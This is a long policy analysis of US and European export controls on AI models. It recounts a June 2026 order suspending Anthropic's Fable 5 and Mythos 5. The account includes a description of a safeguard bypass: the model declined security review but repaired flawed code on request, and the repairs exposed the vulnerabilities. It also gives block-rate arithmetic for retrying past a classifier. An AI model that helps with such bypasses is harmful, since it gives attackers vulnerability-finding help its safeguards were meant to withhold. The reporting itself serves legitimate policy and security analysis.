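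Harvard Law Review draws an analogy to object code. With great effort, a skilled programmer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the regulations don't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If laborious extraction doesn't count as a release in that case, it is hard to see why it should for an AI model. The analogy is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export, although a company that hosts its model sends neither source code nor object code.

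Distillation also requires a large number of answers. A student in Nairobi who asks 20 questions a day would need about 137 years to collect a million. The danger of distillation is a good reason to restrict accounts that ask for millions of answers, but not to treat every foreigner's first question as an export of the model.

BIS seems to have taken this view in January 2025. Its Diffusion Rule controlled weights partly so that people everywhere could keep using the most advanced models through apps and APIs, on which it placed no new restrictions. 4E091 was technically still in the regulations in June 2026, although Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein both write as though it had disappeared by then. But it would not have helped officials stop foreigners from using a hosted model.

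The House has also acted as though the power were missing. Rozenshtein says it passed the Remote Access Security Act because export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over a network. Legislators sometimes confirm powers an agency already has, so the bill doesn't prove that existing law falls short. But together with the agency's own statements, it makes the government's case hard to make.

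Sanctions law reaches further in some ways, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers many kinds of transaction besides exports. The Treasury Department already uses it to bar certain cloud services to Russia. However, the act forbids the government from restricting "informational materials", a category that arguably includes a model's answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that the Commerce Department can apply the Treasury's broader reading to its own regulations, because those regulations rest on a different statute.

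How hard it is to enforce a control on access depends on whom it excludes. A provider can cut off everyone within minutes and can block most users in a particular country by their internet addresses. Blocking people by nationality is much harder. The deemed-export rule does not apply to green card holders, so two colleagues in the same Boston office can have different rights to the same model, and the provider cannot tell from their requests who has which rights.

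### Letters and interim controls

BIS can restrict a model without writing a public rule by sending one company an "is informed" letter, as it could have done over Megaspeed. It does not have to publish the letter or invite comments first. BIS used such letters to stop Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, weeks before the general rules came out, and again for the H20.

The main argument for these letters is speed. If a new model turns out to help people make weapons, a rule that takes six months to write would come too late. But a letter can't by itself turn the use of a hosted model into an export. The letters to Nvidia only had to add a licence requirement, because chips were plainly goods that crossed a border and so were already exports. The letter that Anthropic received in June 2026 depends on whether using a hosted model counts as an export.

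The letter also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. One example in the statute is informing a company that it needs a licence. This helps the government, since Congress evidently expected officials to act before finishing a full rule.

When officials choose the technologies, the same section requires them to allow public comment and to consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect research in the United States, and whether it would stop the technology from spreading. A company could argue that interim controls are only for technologies that have been through this process. The government could answer that interim controls exist for emergencies.

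Officials named AI as a candidate for export control in 2018 but have listed very little AI software since. In January 2020 BIS controlled one narrow kind, which automates the analysis of geospatial imagery such as satellite pictures. Cremean thinks this restraint was sensible. She argues that most controls on AI software would be ineffective, largely because so much of it is open, and that any future ones should be narrow. Her argument is less persuasive for an unpublished model that is well ahead of every open one, because a foreign laboratory can't download an equivalent.

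### The answers

An AI model's answer can be an export even if access to the model is not. If an American engineer emails the design of a missile part to a customer in another country, the email is an export of technical information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the law makes no exception for a design written by an AI model. The regulations define controlled information by what it helps somebody build, regardless of who or what wrote it.

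The State Department controls information about weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which are separate from the BIS regulations. The Law Reform Institute had an ITAR specialist assess answers from models by four leading American developers to find out whether they already produce such information. Every model produced information that the ITAR would probably control in at least one category of weapon. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards.

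The test shows that the problem exists but shows little about how large it is. The institute, with good reason, did not disclose the categories, and nobody checked the answers by building anything from them. A wrong design for a missile part might still count as controlled information, but it would be of little use to an enemy.

One obvious defence is that models learn mostly from the public internet, and both sets of rules exempt information that is already public. Just Security gives three reasons why this doesn't always work:

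- A model can combine scattered facts into instructions that no single source contained.
- The State Department's exemption covers only certain channels, such as bookshops, libraries and some university research, so a page on a public website may not qualify.
- A private answer to one customer is not itself a publication, even if anybody could have asked the question.

The first reason is probably the most important. A working radar design is new even if the textbook and parts catalogue it is based on are both public.

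BIS defines the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" what leaves the country. Because the customer abroad is the recipient, Just Security considers the company that develops and runs the model the most defensible choice of exporter. Civil liability for illegal exports is strict, so the government need not prove intent or carelessness. A company could be liable even if a customer used a jailbreak to bypass the model's safeguards.

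Against this view, BIS told cloud companies in 2009 that they were generally not the exporters of data that customers produced on rented machines, and a customer who spends three hours prompting a model for a design has arguably produced it too. An AI provider's role is much larger than a cloud company's, since its model generates the text, but the comparison with the engineer's email weakens as the customer contributes more. Responsibility is also harder to assign when another firm builds an American model into its product. If a Dutch company's engineering app passes an answer to a user in Iran, the model's developer may know only about the Dutch company.

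Companies face a similar problem with their own staff. An unreleased model may have fewer safeguards than the public version. If a foreign employee in California gets a controlled design from it, that may count as a deemed export. Universities and defence contractors handle this risk with technology control plans, which combine staff screening, training, restricted systems and records of who saw what. An AI company can adopt similar plans because it knows its employees' nationalities.

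Deciding whether one piece of information is controlled often takes an expert hours, and the result depends on who receives it. An AI company can't do this for millions of customers. Just Security gives the example of a document that may need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, may count as a deemed export if a South African reads it in the United States, and may be forbidden for a Russian in Russia.

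Suppose a provider's models give 100 million answers a day, and one in 10,000 is technical enough to need checking. If each check took two hours, the 10,000 daily checks would require 2,500 specialists working eight hours every day, and customers would wait hours for those answers. Blocking every subject on the control lists would be quicker, but the lists cover much of aerospace, electronics and manufacturing.

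Just Security therefore recommends that officials focus on the most sensitive subjects, not demand perfect compliance, and consider whether foreign models give the same answers. This would work much like the safety classifiers that providers already use. Those classifiers block dangerous answers for all users regardless of nationality, which restricts Americans more than export law requires but is far easier to run.

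### The dispute over encryption

The US government has tried before to control the export of software that anyone could copy. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption programs as munitions, alongside tanks and missiles. It wanted to keep foreign governments and criminals from using codes that American intelligence agencies couldn't break.

Companies could fairly easily export weak encryption, which usually meant encryption with a 40-bit secret key. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, so a determined attacker can try them all. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The version for Americans used 128-bit keys. A machine that could test every 40-bit key in one second would take about 10 billion billion years to test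 every 128-bit key.

The controls also treated the same program differently on paper and on disk. The State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a book that contained encryption source code but refused to let him export a diskette with the same code. Supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, legally took advantage of this by printing the source code of one version in 12 volumes with more than 6,000 pages, shipping the books to Europe and scanning them there.

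Three lawsuits tested whether the controls violated the constitutional right to free speech:

- **Karn.** A district court in Washington rejected Karn's claim in 1996. It held that the government was regulating the diskette for what it could do and not for the ideas in it. An appeals court sent the case back after responsibility for encryption moved to the Commerce Department.
- **Bernstein.** Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised as a student. In 1999 an appeals court panel in California ruled in his favour by two votes to one. It held that source code can be a way for scientists to express ideas, and that requiring a licence before publication was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules first.
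- **Junger.** Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. In 2000 another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech, but added that the government may have more room to regulate it because it also makes computers do things. It too sent the case back because the rules had changed.

The courts gave source code some protection but did not settle how much. The California panel stressed that it was not ruling on all software.

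The US National Research Council concluded in 1996 that export controls had helped to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad, though it still recommended loosening them. American companies lost sales, and many sold a product with weak encryption everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. Online shopping and banking also needed strong encryption, and the industry lobbied hard for it.

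In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most retail encryption products of any strength after a single technical review. Anyone could publish source code after notifying officials. But many websites and browsers continued to support the weak encryption made for foreign customers. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick them into using it and then break it, which made Americans less safe too.

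The dispute also affected how the regulations define an export. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defined the export of encryption programs separately from that of other software. Under that definition, merely putting a program where people abroad could download it might count as an export. The current regulations still treat encryption separately. Because officials wrote a specific rule to make availability enough for encryption, it is harder to argue that the general definition makes it enough for AI models.

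### Where the comparison with encryption breaks down

Encryption programs were small enough that programmers reduced the central calculation of one leading method to a few lines and printed it on T-shirts. The weights of a trillion-parameter model would fill a billion pages at 1,000 numbers to a page. Anyone who stole them would also need at least 13 H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to load the model at one byte per parameter, whereas the encryption program PGP ran on a home computer. Chip controls can therefore support a control on weights, while encryption controls in the 1990s had no equivalent support.

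Secrecy is a bigger difference. The mathematics behind strong encryption was published in academic journals, so a competent programmer abroad could write a new version from the description. A developer's published account of a frontier model is nowhere near enough to reproduce the model without a vast amount of computing power. An export control would help the developer protect information it already wants to keep secret.

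Open-weight models are much closer to the encryption case. Copies are already abroad, foreign developers make some of the best models, and a control would apply mostly to researchers and small firms. BIS acknowledged this when it exempted published weights. Requiring developers to get permission before publishing weights would also invite an objection like Bernstein's.

A free speech objection to export controls would be weaker for model weights than it was for source code. Judges protected source code partly because programmers read it to learn from each other. Nobody can read a trillion weights that way, although researchers do exchange and study them, and the court in Junger v. Daley compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read either. A court would probably care more about what weights do than about any idea they express, especially if the developer keeps them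 secret and so expresses nothing.

Free speech matters most for a model's answers, which are ordinary language. The model has no constitutional rights, but Americans have a right to receive information, including from abroad, and a company might claim its choices about what the model says as its own speech. A control that cut off only foreigners outside the United States, who generally can't invoke the US Constitution, would be easier to defend than one that also reached foreigners living there or led a provider to cut off Americans. But the government has long restricted detailed weapons information, and a court is unlikely to protect a missile design just because a chatbot wrote it.

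Export law makes some allowance for speech by exempting published information. Harvard Law Review suggests that this gives Anthropic "a plausible out", since Fable 5 was widely available. But making a model's answers available seems different from publishing the model itself. Millions of people could ask Fable 5 questions, but none of them could download it or pass it on, which is what publication normally involves.

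### The European and multilateral position

The main international lists of controlled goods come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their export rules on weapons and dual-use items. The European Union bases much of its list on them. SIPRI finds that these lists could cover some AI models, but that governments interpret the lists differently and many have no clear position.

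Under the Wassenaar definitions, a model can count as software or as technology. Software is controlled if it is "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item. Technology is controlled if a controlled item needs it to reach the performance that makes the item sensitive. A model trained to guide a particular missile would probably meet either test, but a chatbot designed for general use would probably meet neither, even if it could help an engineer with the same missile.

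SIPRI suggests that officials look at how a developer built the model. Basic learning algorithms have too many uses to control, but training data can reveal more about a model's purpose. Thousands of labelled pictures of tanks, for example, point fairly clearly to a military use. Many arms manufacturers prepare their own data, which makes such cases easier to recognise. This approach works much better for specialised military models than for the general-purpose models that worry the US government.

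Governments can also use catch-all rules to control unlisted items that are going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to a military user in a country under a UN arms embargo. These rules depend on the exporter knowing or learning how the items will be used. SIPRI notes that countries have not agreed which uses of AI in conventional weapons are dangerous enough to deserve special treatment.

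Unlike American law, the EU's regulation on dual-use exports counts making software or technology available electronically to people outside the Union as an export, which matters for hosted models. The wording clearly covers a file that a customer in Brazil can download from a server in Germany. Whether it also covers a model the customer can only query is less certain, because the customer never receives the software, and a European court might face the same argument about potential access as an American one.

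SIPRI recommends that governments publish their interpretations, list particular sensitive systems such as facial recognition, and extend military catch-all rules to more high-risk buyers. Adding entries to the Wassenaar lists would be slow because every member, including Russia, has to agree. The EU or a smaller group of allies could act sooner, but developers in other countries could still supply the same customers.

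## What happened when the United States restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to the use of a hosted AI model, a step the law firm Mayer Brown called unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic needed a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The company turned both models off for everyone that evening, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

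### From the release to the shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government the date several times and nobody had objected. On 2 June the White House had issued an executive order inviting developers to show officials their most advanced models before release. Taking part was voluntary, but according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the order.

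Officials already had doubts about whom Anthropic was supplying. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the government had approved 111 organisations to receive the earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked, according to a source close to Anthropic, so an account-level control dealt with that worry. But the longer list damaged trust, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

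Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

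Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 pm Eastern Time in which officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

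Lutnick told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that until further notice the company needed a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Until that week, the public knew about its contents mainly from Anthropic's description.

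The letter cited two legal powers, a provision on interim controls for emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that he feared the models would be diverted to such services, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not say why officials expected this. Mayer Brown points out that the government had never before used a country-specific rule to restrict all foreigners worldwide. It was also doubtful whether using a hosted model counts as an export.

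### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans too

Americans inside the United States could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic cut them off because it couldn't distinguish them from other users. Doing so would have required checking where each user was and whether they were a citizen or permanent resident. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately.

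Asking for identity documents would have taken time and still not settled everyone's status. An ordinary American driving licence doesn't show whether the holder is a citizen, and a French passport doesn't show whether the holder has a green card, which would exempt them. Many people use Claude through an employer's account, so the employer would have had to certify the status of everyone with access.

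Anthropic also could not safely rely on a very good but imperfect check. If 50 million foreigners tried to use Fable 5 and the check stopped 99.9 per cent of them, 50,000 would still get through. Each could count as a breach of the law, and the government can impose civil penalties without proving intent, so a careful company would switch the model off.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including those in the United States. Read literally, it barred some of the engineers best placed to repair Fable 5's safeguards from using the model.

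The total shutdown may have been closer to what officials wanted than the letter's wording suggests. They had first asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or take the models down, and taking them down would have cut off Americans too. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If officials wanted Fable 5 offline until someone repaired it, nationality mattered mainly because export law gave them power over foreigners' access.

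### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's account on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the flaw. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

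A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. The two accounts may describe the same conversation. Anthropic openly said that the bypass was minor and didn't justify withdrawing the model, and an official who disagreed could easily have heard that as a refusal.

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, provides the best independent description of the bypass. Anthropic gave her the Amazon researchers' paper and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked, and a repair reveals where the flaw was. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn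 the repairs into scripts that tested them.

Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. But Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to find weak points in somebody else's software. Anthropic itself said that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If those tests are right, the outputs in Amazon's paper gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from several other companies' models.

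The tests don't establish how much more the technique could have extracted from Fable 5. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities, but Anthropic said the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Known and planted flaws are a poor test of which account is right, because weaker models can find many of them too.

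The blogger thezvi proposed a more informative experiment in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Testers would take real, unpatched software in which Mythos had exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Without knowing where the flaw was, they would try to attack the software with Fable 5 and the reported technique, then compare their results with those of people using the other two models. A clear advantage for Fable 5 would support the government.

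The government had its own evaluators. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment makes the emergency harder to understand, although even extraordinarily strong safeguards can be too weak for a very dangerous model.

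Politics also made the government's motives harder to judge. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the company's refusal to allow some military uses of Claude. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat," a remark Kahn repeats. Sacks denied that the earlier disputes had played any part.

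### The reported Chinese connection

Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported another motive. One unnamed person familiar with the matter said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it had got in or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials had never raised the suspected access when discussing the bypass and the export controls with the company.

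A single anonymous source is weak support for such a serious claim, and later retellings made it sound more specific. Fortune (2026) summarised the report as a suspicion that the group had already used the jailbreak Amazon discovered. Albergotti's article says only that the group had accessed Mythos, which could equally have happened through a partner's account. The suspicion is plausible because, according to Tom's Hardware, unauthorised people had reached the restricted Mythos model in April using information from a data breach.

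A better filter on Fable 5 would not stop an intruder who has a partner's login to Mythos 5. Anthropic would have to find and close the account.

### The security experts' letter

On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, asked Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. Their open letter, which SC Media calls "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", had more than 40 signatories by that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and about 100 the next day, including people from Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Sophos.

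They argued that defenders need the best available models because attackers will use whatever they can get. They also said that models in this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that other models could do the code review described in Amazon's findings.

The signatories knew a lot about defensive work, so their view of what defenders had lost deserves weight. They were less able to judge the bypass, since Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't yet read the paper. They also went further than Anthropic in claiming that the models weren't special. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model, and Kahn notes that Mythos was the first to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks.

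### Customers, allies and a lawsuit

Anthropic's other models stayed online, which limited the damage. Developers who had been testing Fable 5 went back to GPT-5.5 or an older Claude, according to The Next Web, and subscribers lost a free trial that was due to run until 22 June. Few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days it was on sale.

One American customer, Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", as quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), because its market moves so fast that it could not recover what it lost while the model was unavailable. That seems overstated for a tool it had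 used for at most three days, though even a short delay can hurt a small company with well-funded competitors.

Legion's legal arguments were stronger. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion said the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, which sanctions law protects. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion filed, so there was no longer an order for an injunction to block.

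The order also affected the US government and its allies. The NSA lost access to the latest version of Mythos, which it had been using, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. The nationality restriction excluded the UK AI Security Institute, which tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, as thezvi complained. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that European officials were frustrated to find that their access depended on decisions in Washington.

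The letter went to only one company, but it also influenced how OpenAI, a competitor, released its next models. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, although it said such reviews should not become the long-term default.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington within days of the shutdown. By 16 June the first round of talks had ended without agreement, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build.

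The first concession came on 26 June in a letter from Lutnick, which covered Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5. He wrote that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 without a licence to more than 100 American companies and agencies listed in an annex, and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could use it again too.

The more dangerous model came back first because Anthropic knew who its users were. The exemption for foreign employees removed the problem that had caused the shutdown. A French engineer at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5, and nobody had to check her passport. Lutnick had in effect replaced a nationality restriction with a list of approved customers, much like the one Anthropic used before 12 June.

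Fable 5 took longer because anyone could sign up for it. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's paper in more than 99 per cent of cases. Moussouris had warned that any attempted fix would only weaken the model for defenders. She was partly right, because although the classifier blocks the behaviour, it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

Someone could still get past a 99 per cent block rate by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, a person who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But 100 blocked requests from one account are easy to spot in 30 days of stored traffic, so Anthropic can suspend the account. Anthropic also says that the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

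On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that, in exchange for the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to find and deal with security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic says its commitments include giving officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, telling them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and providing computing power for government research.

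William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, had expected this kind of settlement but doubted it would last. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he argued that a technical fix is never permanent or foolproof. Anthropic agrees in part, since it thinks no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

### How well the order fitted its purpose

The order was very imprecise if officials wanted to keep the models from foreign military intelligence. By Anthropic's count, it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of whom had no connection to any intelligence service. Anthropic already barred users in China. The order did stop people who got around that ban through resellers and false accounts, but only by cutting off everyone else too.

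The order also could not stop anyone from getting the results that had caused the alarm, if Anthropic's tests are right, because Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open model, can produce them. A US official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. That would explain why GPT-5.5 stayed online, but it means the order's value depended on abilities that Amazon's paper may not have shown anyone gaining access to.

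Lutnick's order was very easy to enforce because one American company, Anthropic, controlled all access to the models. It complied in under five hours. Smugglers can relabel a server and ship it to China, but customers had no copies of Fable 5 to hide. The rule as written would have been harder to enforce if Anthropic had managed to keep Americans online, since any of them could have passed the model's answers to a foreigner, as the R Street Institute notes.

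The restriction was also unusually easy to undo. One letter ended it after 18 days, and customers had the model back the next day. The ban on Nvidia's H20 lasted about three months and cost the company billions of dollars in excess stock and orders, whereas Anthropic had no stock to write off. But the extra false alarms continued after the order ended, and customers had learned that they could suddenly lose access on a Friday evening. The law firm Spencer Fane titled its review of the settlement *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

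### Could a narrower restriction have met the concern?

Anthropic had several other ways to respond on 12 June. The table sets them against the technique in Amazon's paper.

| Restriction | Effect on the reported technique | Who else it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts that had used it | Stops only the users Anthropic finds | Defenders doing the same work |
| Send all requests to repair code to Opus 4.8 | Denies Fable 5's help with most attempts | Every programmer using Fable 5 |
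| Train a classifier for the technique | Blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts | Some programmers with harmless requests |
| Open Fable 5 only to vetted organisations | Stops everyone without approval | Nearly all customers |
| Turn the model off | Stops everyone | Every customer |

Suspending accounts would not have been enough, because anyone could use the technique and a user who had never tried it would have no record to act on. Anthropic could still have searched its stored traffic for earlier attempts, because it keeps requests for 30 days and Fable 5 had been out for three.

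Blocking a type of request looks much more promising. Anthropic eventually solved the reported problem that way, though training the classifier took part of the 18 days. In the meantime, it could have used its existing fallback to send all code repair requests to Opus 4.8. That would have badly annoyed programmers but left Fable 5 available for everything else. Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, so attackers would have lost only what Fable 5 could do beyond that, which was the ability that worried officials.

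The strongest argument that a narrower control would have fallen short is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards separated the public from hacking abilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release. Amazon's researchers had found one hole in those safeguards within days. Anthropic could close that hole but not the ones nobody had reported, and if an attacker found one of those first, a later suspension could not recall the exploit. Officials would also have had to trust Anthropic to build and run the narrower control while it denied that the problem was serious and was preparing to sell its shares to the public.

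In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless finds the government's case for acting first persuasive. Loveless considers it more conservative to stop the export and judge the technical merits afterwards. This approach suits a hosted model because nobody can take back a dangerous answer, but the provider can restore access within a day if the alarm proves false.

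This argument supports a short stop better than a long one. Suppose the shutdown cost Anthropic and its customers $50 million a day, and a serious bypass left open would cause $10 billion of damage. A three-day stop to test the bypass would cost $150 million, which would be worthwhile if the chance that the bypass was serious exceeded 1.5 per cent. An 18-day stop would cost $900 million, so the chance would have to exceed 9 per cent. Officials should also have had a much better estimate of that chance after a few days of testing.

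The settlement also weakens the argument about unknown jailbreaks. Fable 5 came back with the same kind of safeguard plus one more classifier, and nobody claimed that it could now resist every jailbreak. If officials could accept that on 30 June, unknown jailbreaks alone can't have required a shutdown. By then they had gained Anthropic's cooperation, including earlier testing and quicker warnings. Whether they needed an export order to get it depends on what Amodei said on the telephone on 12 June, which the two sides dispute.

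The restriction on Mythos 5 is harder to defend than the one on Fable 5. Anthropic had chosen the small group of organisations that used Mythos 5, and many of them already had it without the safeguards that the bypass concerned. Officials could have sent Anthropic a list of approved organisations on the first day, as they did two weeks later. The most plausible reason for cutting off all of them at once is that officials suspected one had let somebody else in, and nobody yet knew which. The only public evidence for this is a single source cited by Albergotti.

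## Who decides on a restriction, and how can it be contested?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed and lifted the June order by letter, and never published the standard he applied. A customer whose account Anthropic closes may be just as puzzled about the reason, but can usually buy a similar service elsewhere the same day. The two decisions also differ in what the restricted person learns beforehand and who can overturn them.

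### Notice, reasons and appeal

A provider's power over an account comes from its contract with the customer. OpenAI's terms for vetted cybersecurity users let it end access at its sole discretion. The consumer terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 were slightly narrower because they named grounds for suspension, such as a breach of the rules or a legal obligation. But the company itself decided whether a ground applied, and Anthropic could act without notice.

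Users of both companies can appeal, but the company is then judging its own decision. Anthropic reversed about one in ten of the bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026. A customer could also sue, but the 2025 terms limited most consumers' damages to $100 or their recent payments, whichever was greater, and few people would go to court for that amount.

Under the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must tell an applicant within five days that it intends to refuse a licence. It must also give the legal basis and as much detail as national security allows. The applicant has 20 days to respond and can later appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS. The under secretary's decision is final, and the refusal normally stands while the appeal is pending.

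BIS has quicker procedures that give companies less protection. A company usually learns it is on the Entity List when BIS publishes the listing. An "is informed" letter also comes without warning.

| Decision | Notice beforehand | Reasons | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider closes a consumer account | None guaranteed | Whatever the provider chooses to give | The provider |
| BIS refuses a licence | 20 days to respond | Legal basis and any details officials can disclose | The head of BIS |
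| BIS adds a company to the Entity List | None | A short public explanation | A committee of several departments, which must agree unanimously |
| BIS sends an "is informed" letter | None | Whatever the letter contains | BIS, by granting a licence or withdrawing the letter |

Anthropic could have applied for a licence in June, and the appeal rules don't expressly exclude "is informed" letters. But an appeal would have gone to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and to grant it he would have had to overrule Lutnick, his boss.

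Companies can challenge a restriction in court only on limited grounds. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually rely on when they ask judges to strike down arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. A company can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, as Legion LegalTech did in its lawsuit. A judge could therefore have decided whether using a hosted model counts as an export, but probably not the main disagreement between Anthropic and the government, which was whether Amazon's bypass was serious enough to justify the order.

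Congress had reasons for limiting court review of export decisions. These decisions often depend on secret intelligence and on relations with other countries, which judges are badly placed to assess, and a long court case could let a dangerous shipment leave. These reasons apply better to refusing one shipment than to restricting a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

BIS also gives its reasons to the exporter, which may not be the party losing access. If it refuses a licence for H200s, Nvidia learns why, but the hospital that ordered them may not. Anthropic's customers were in a similar position in June. Officials can avoid these duties by informally asking companies to limit access. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so there was no formal decision to appeal.

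### Added risk or dangerous ability?

An appeal is of little use without a standard for judging the decision. Hoefer distinguishes an incremental-risk standard, under which the government restricts a model only if it materially adds to what an adversary can already do, from a capability standard, under which a dangerous ability is enough to justify a restriction, even if other models have it too.

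The best argument for the incremental-risk standard is that restricting a widely available ability does considerable harm to American companies and their allies while denying an adversary almost nothing. Anthropic made essentially this argument in defence of Fable 5 in June.

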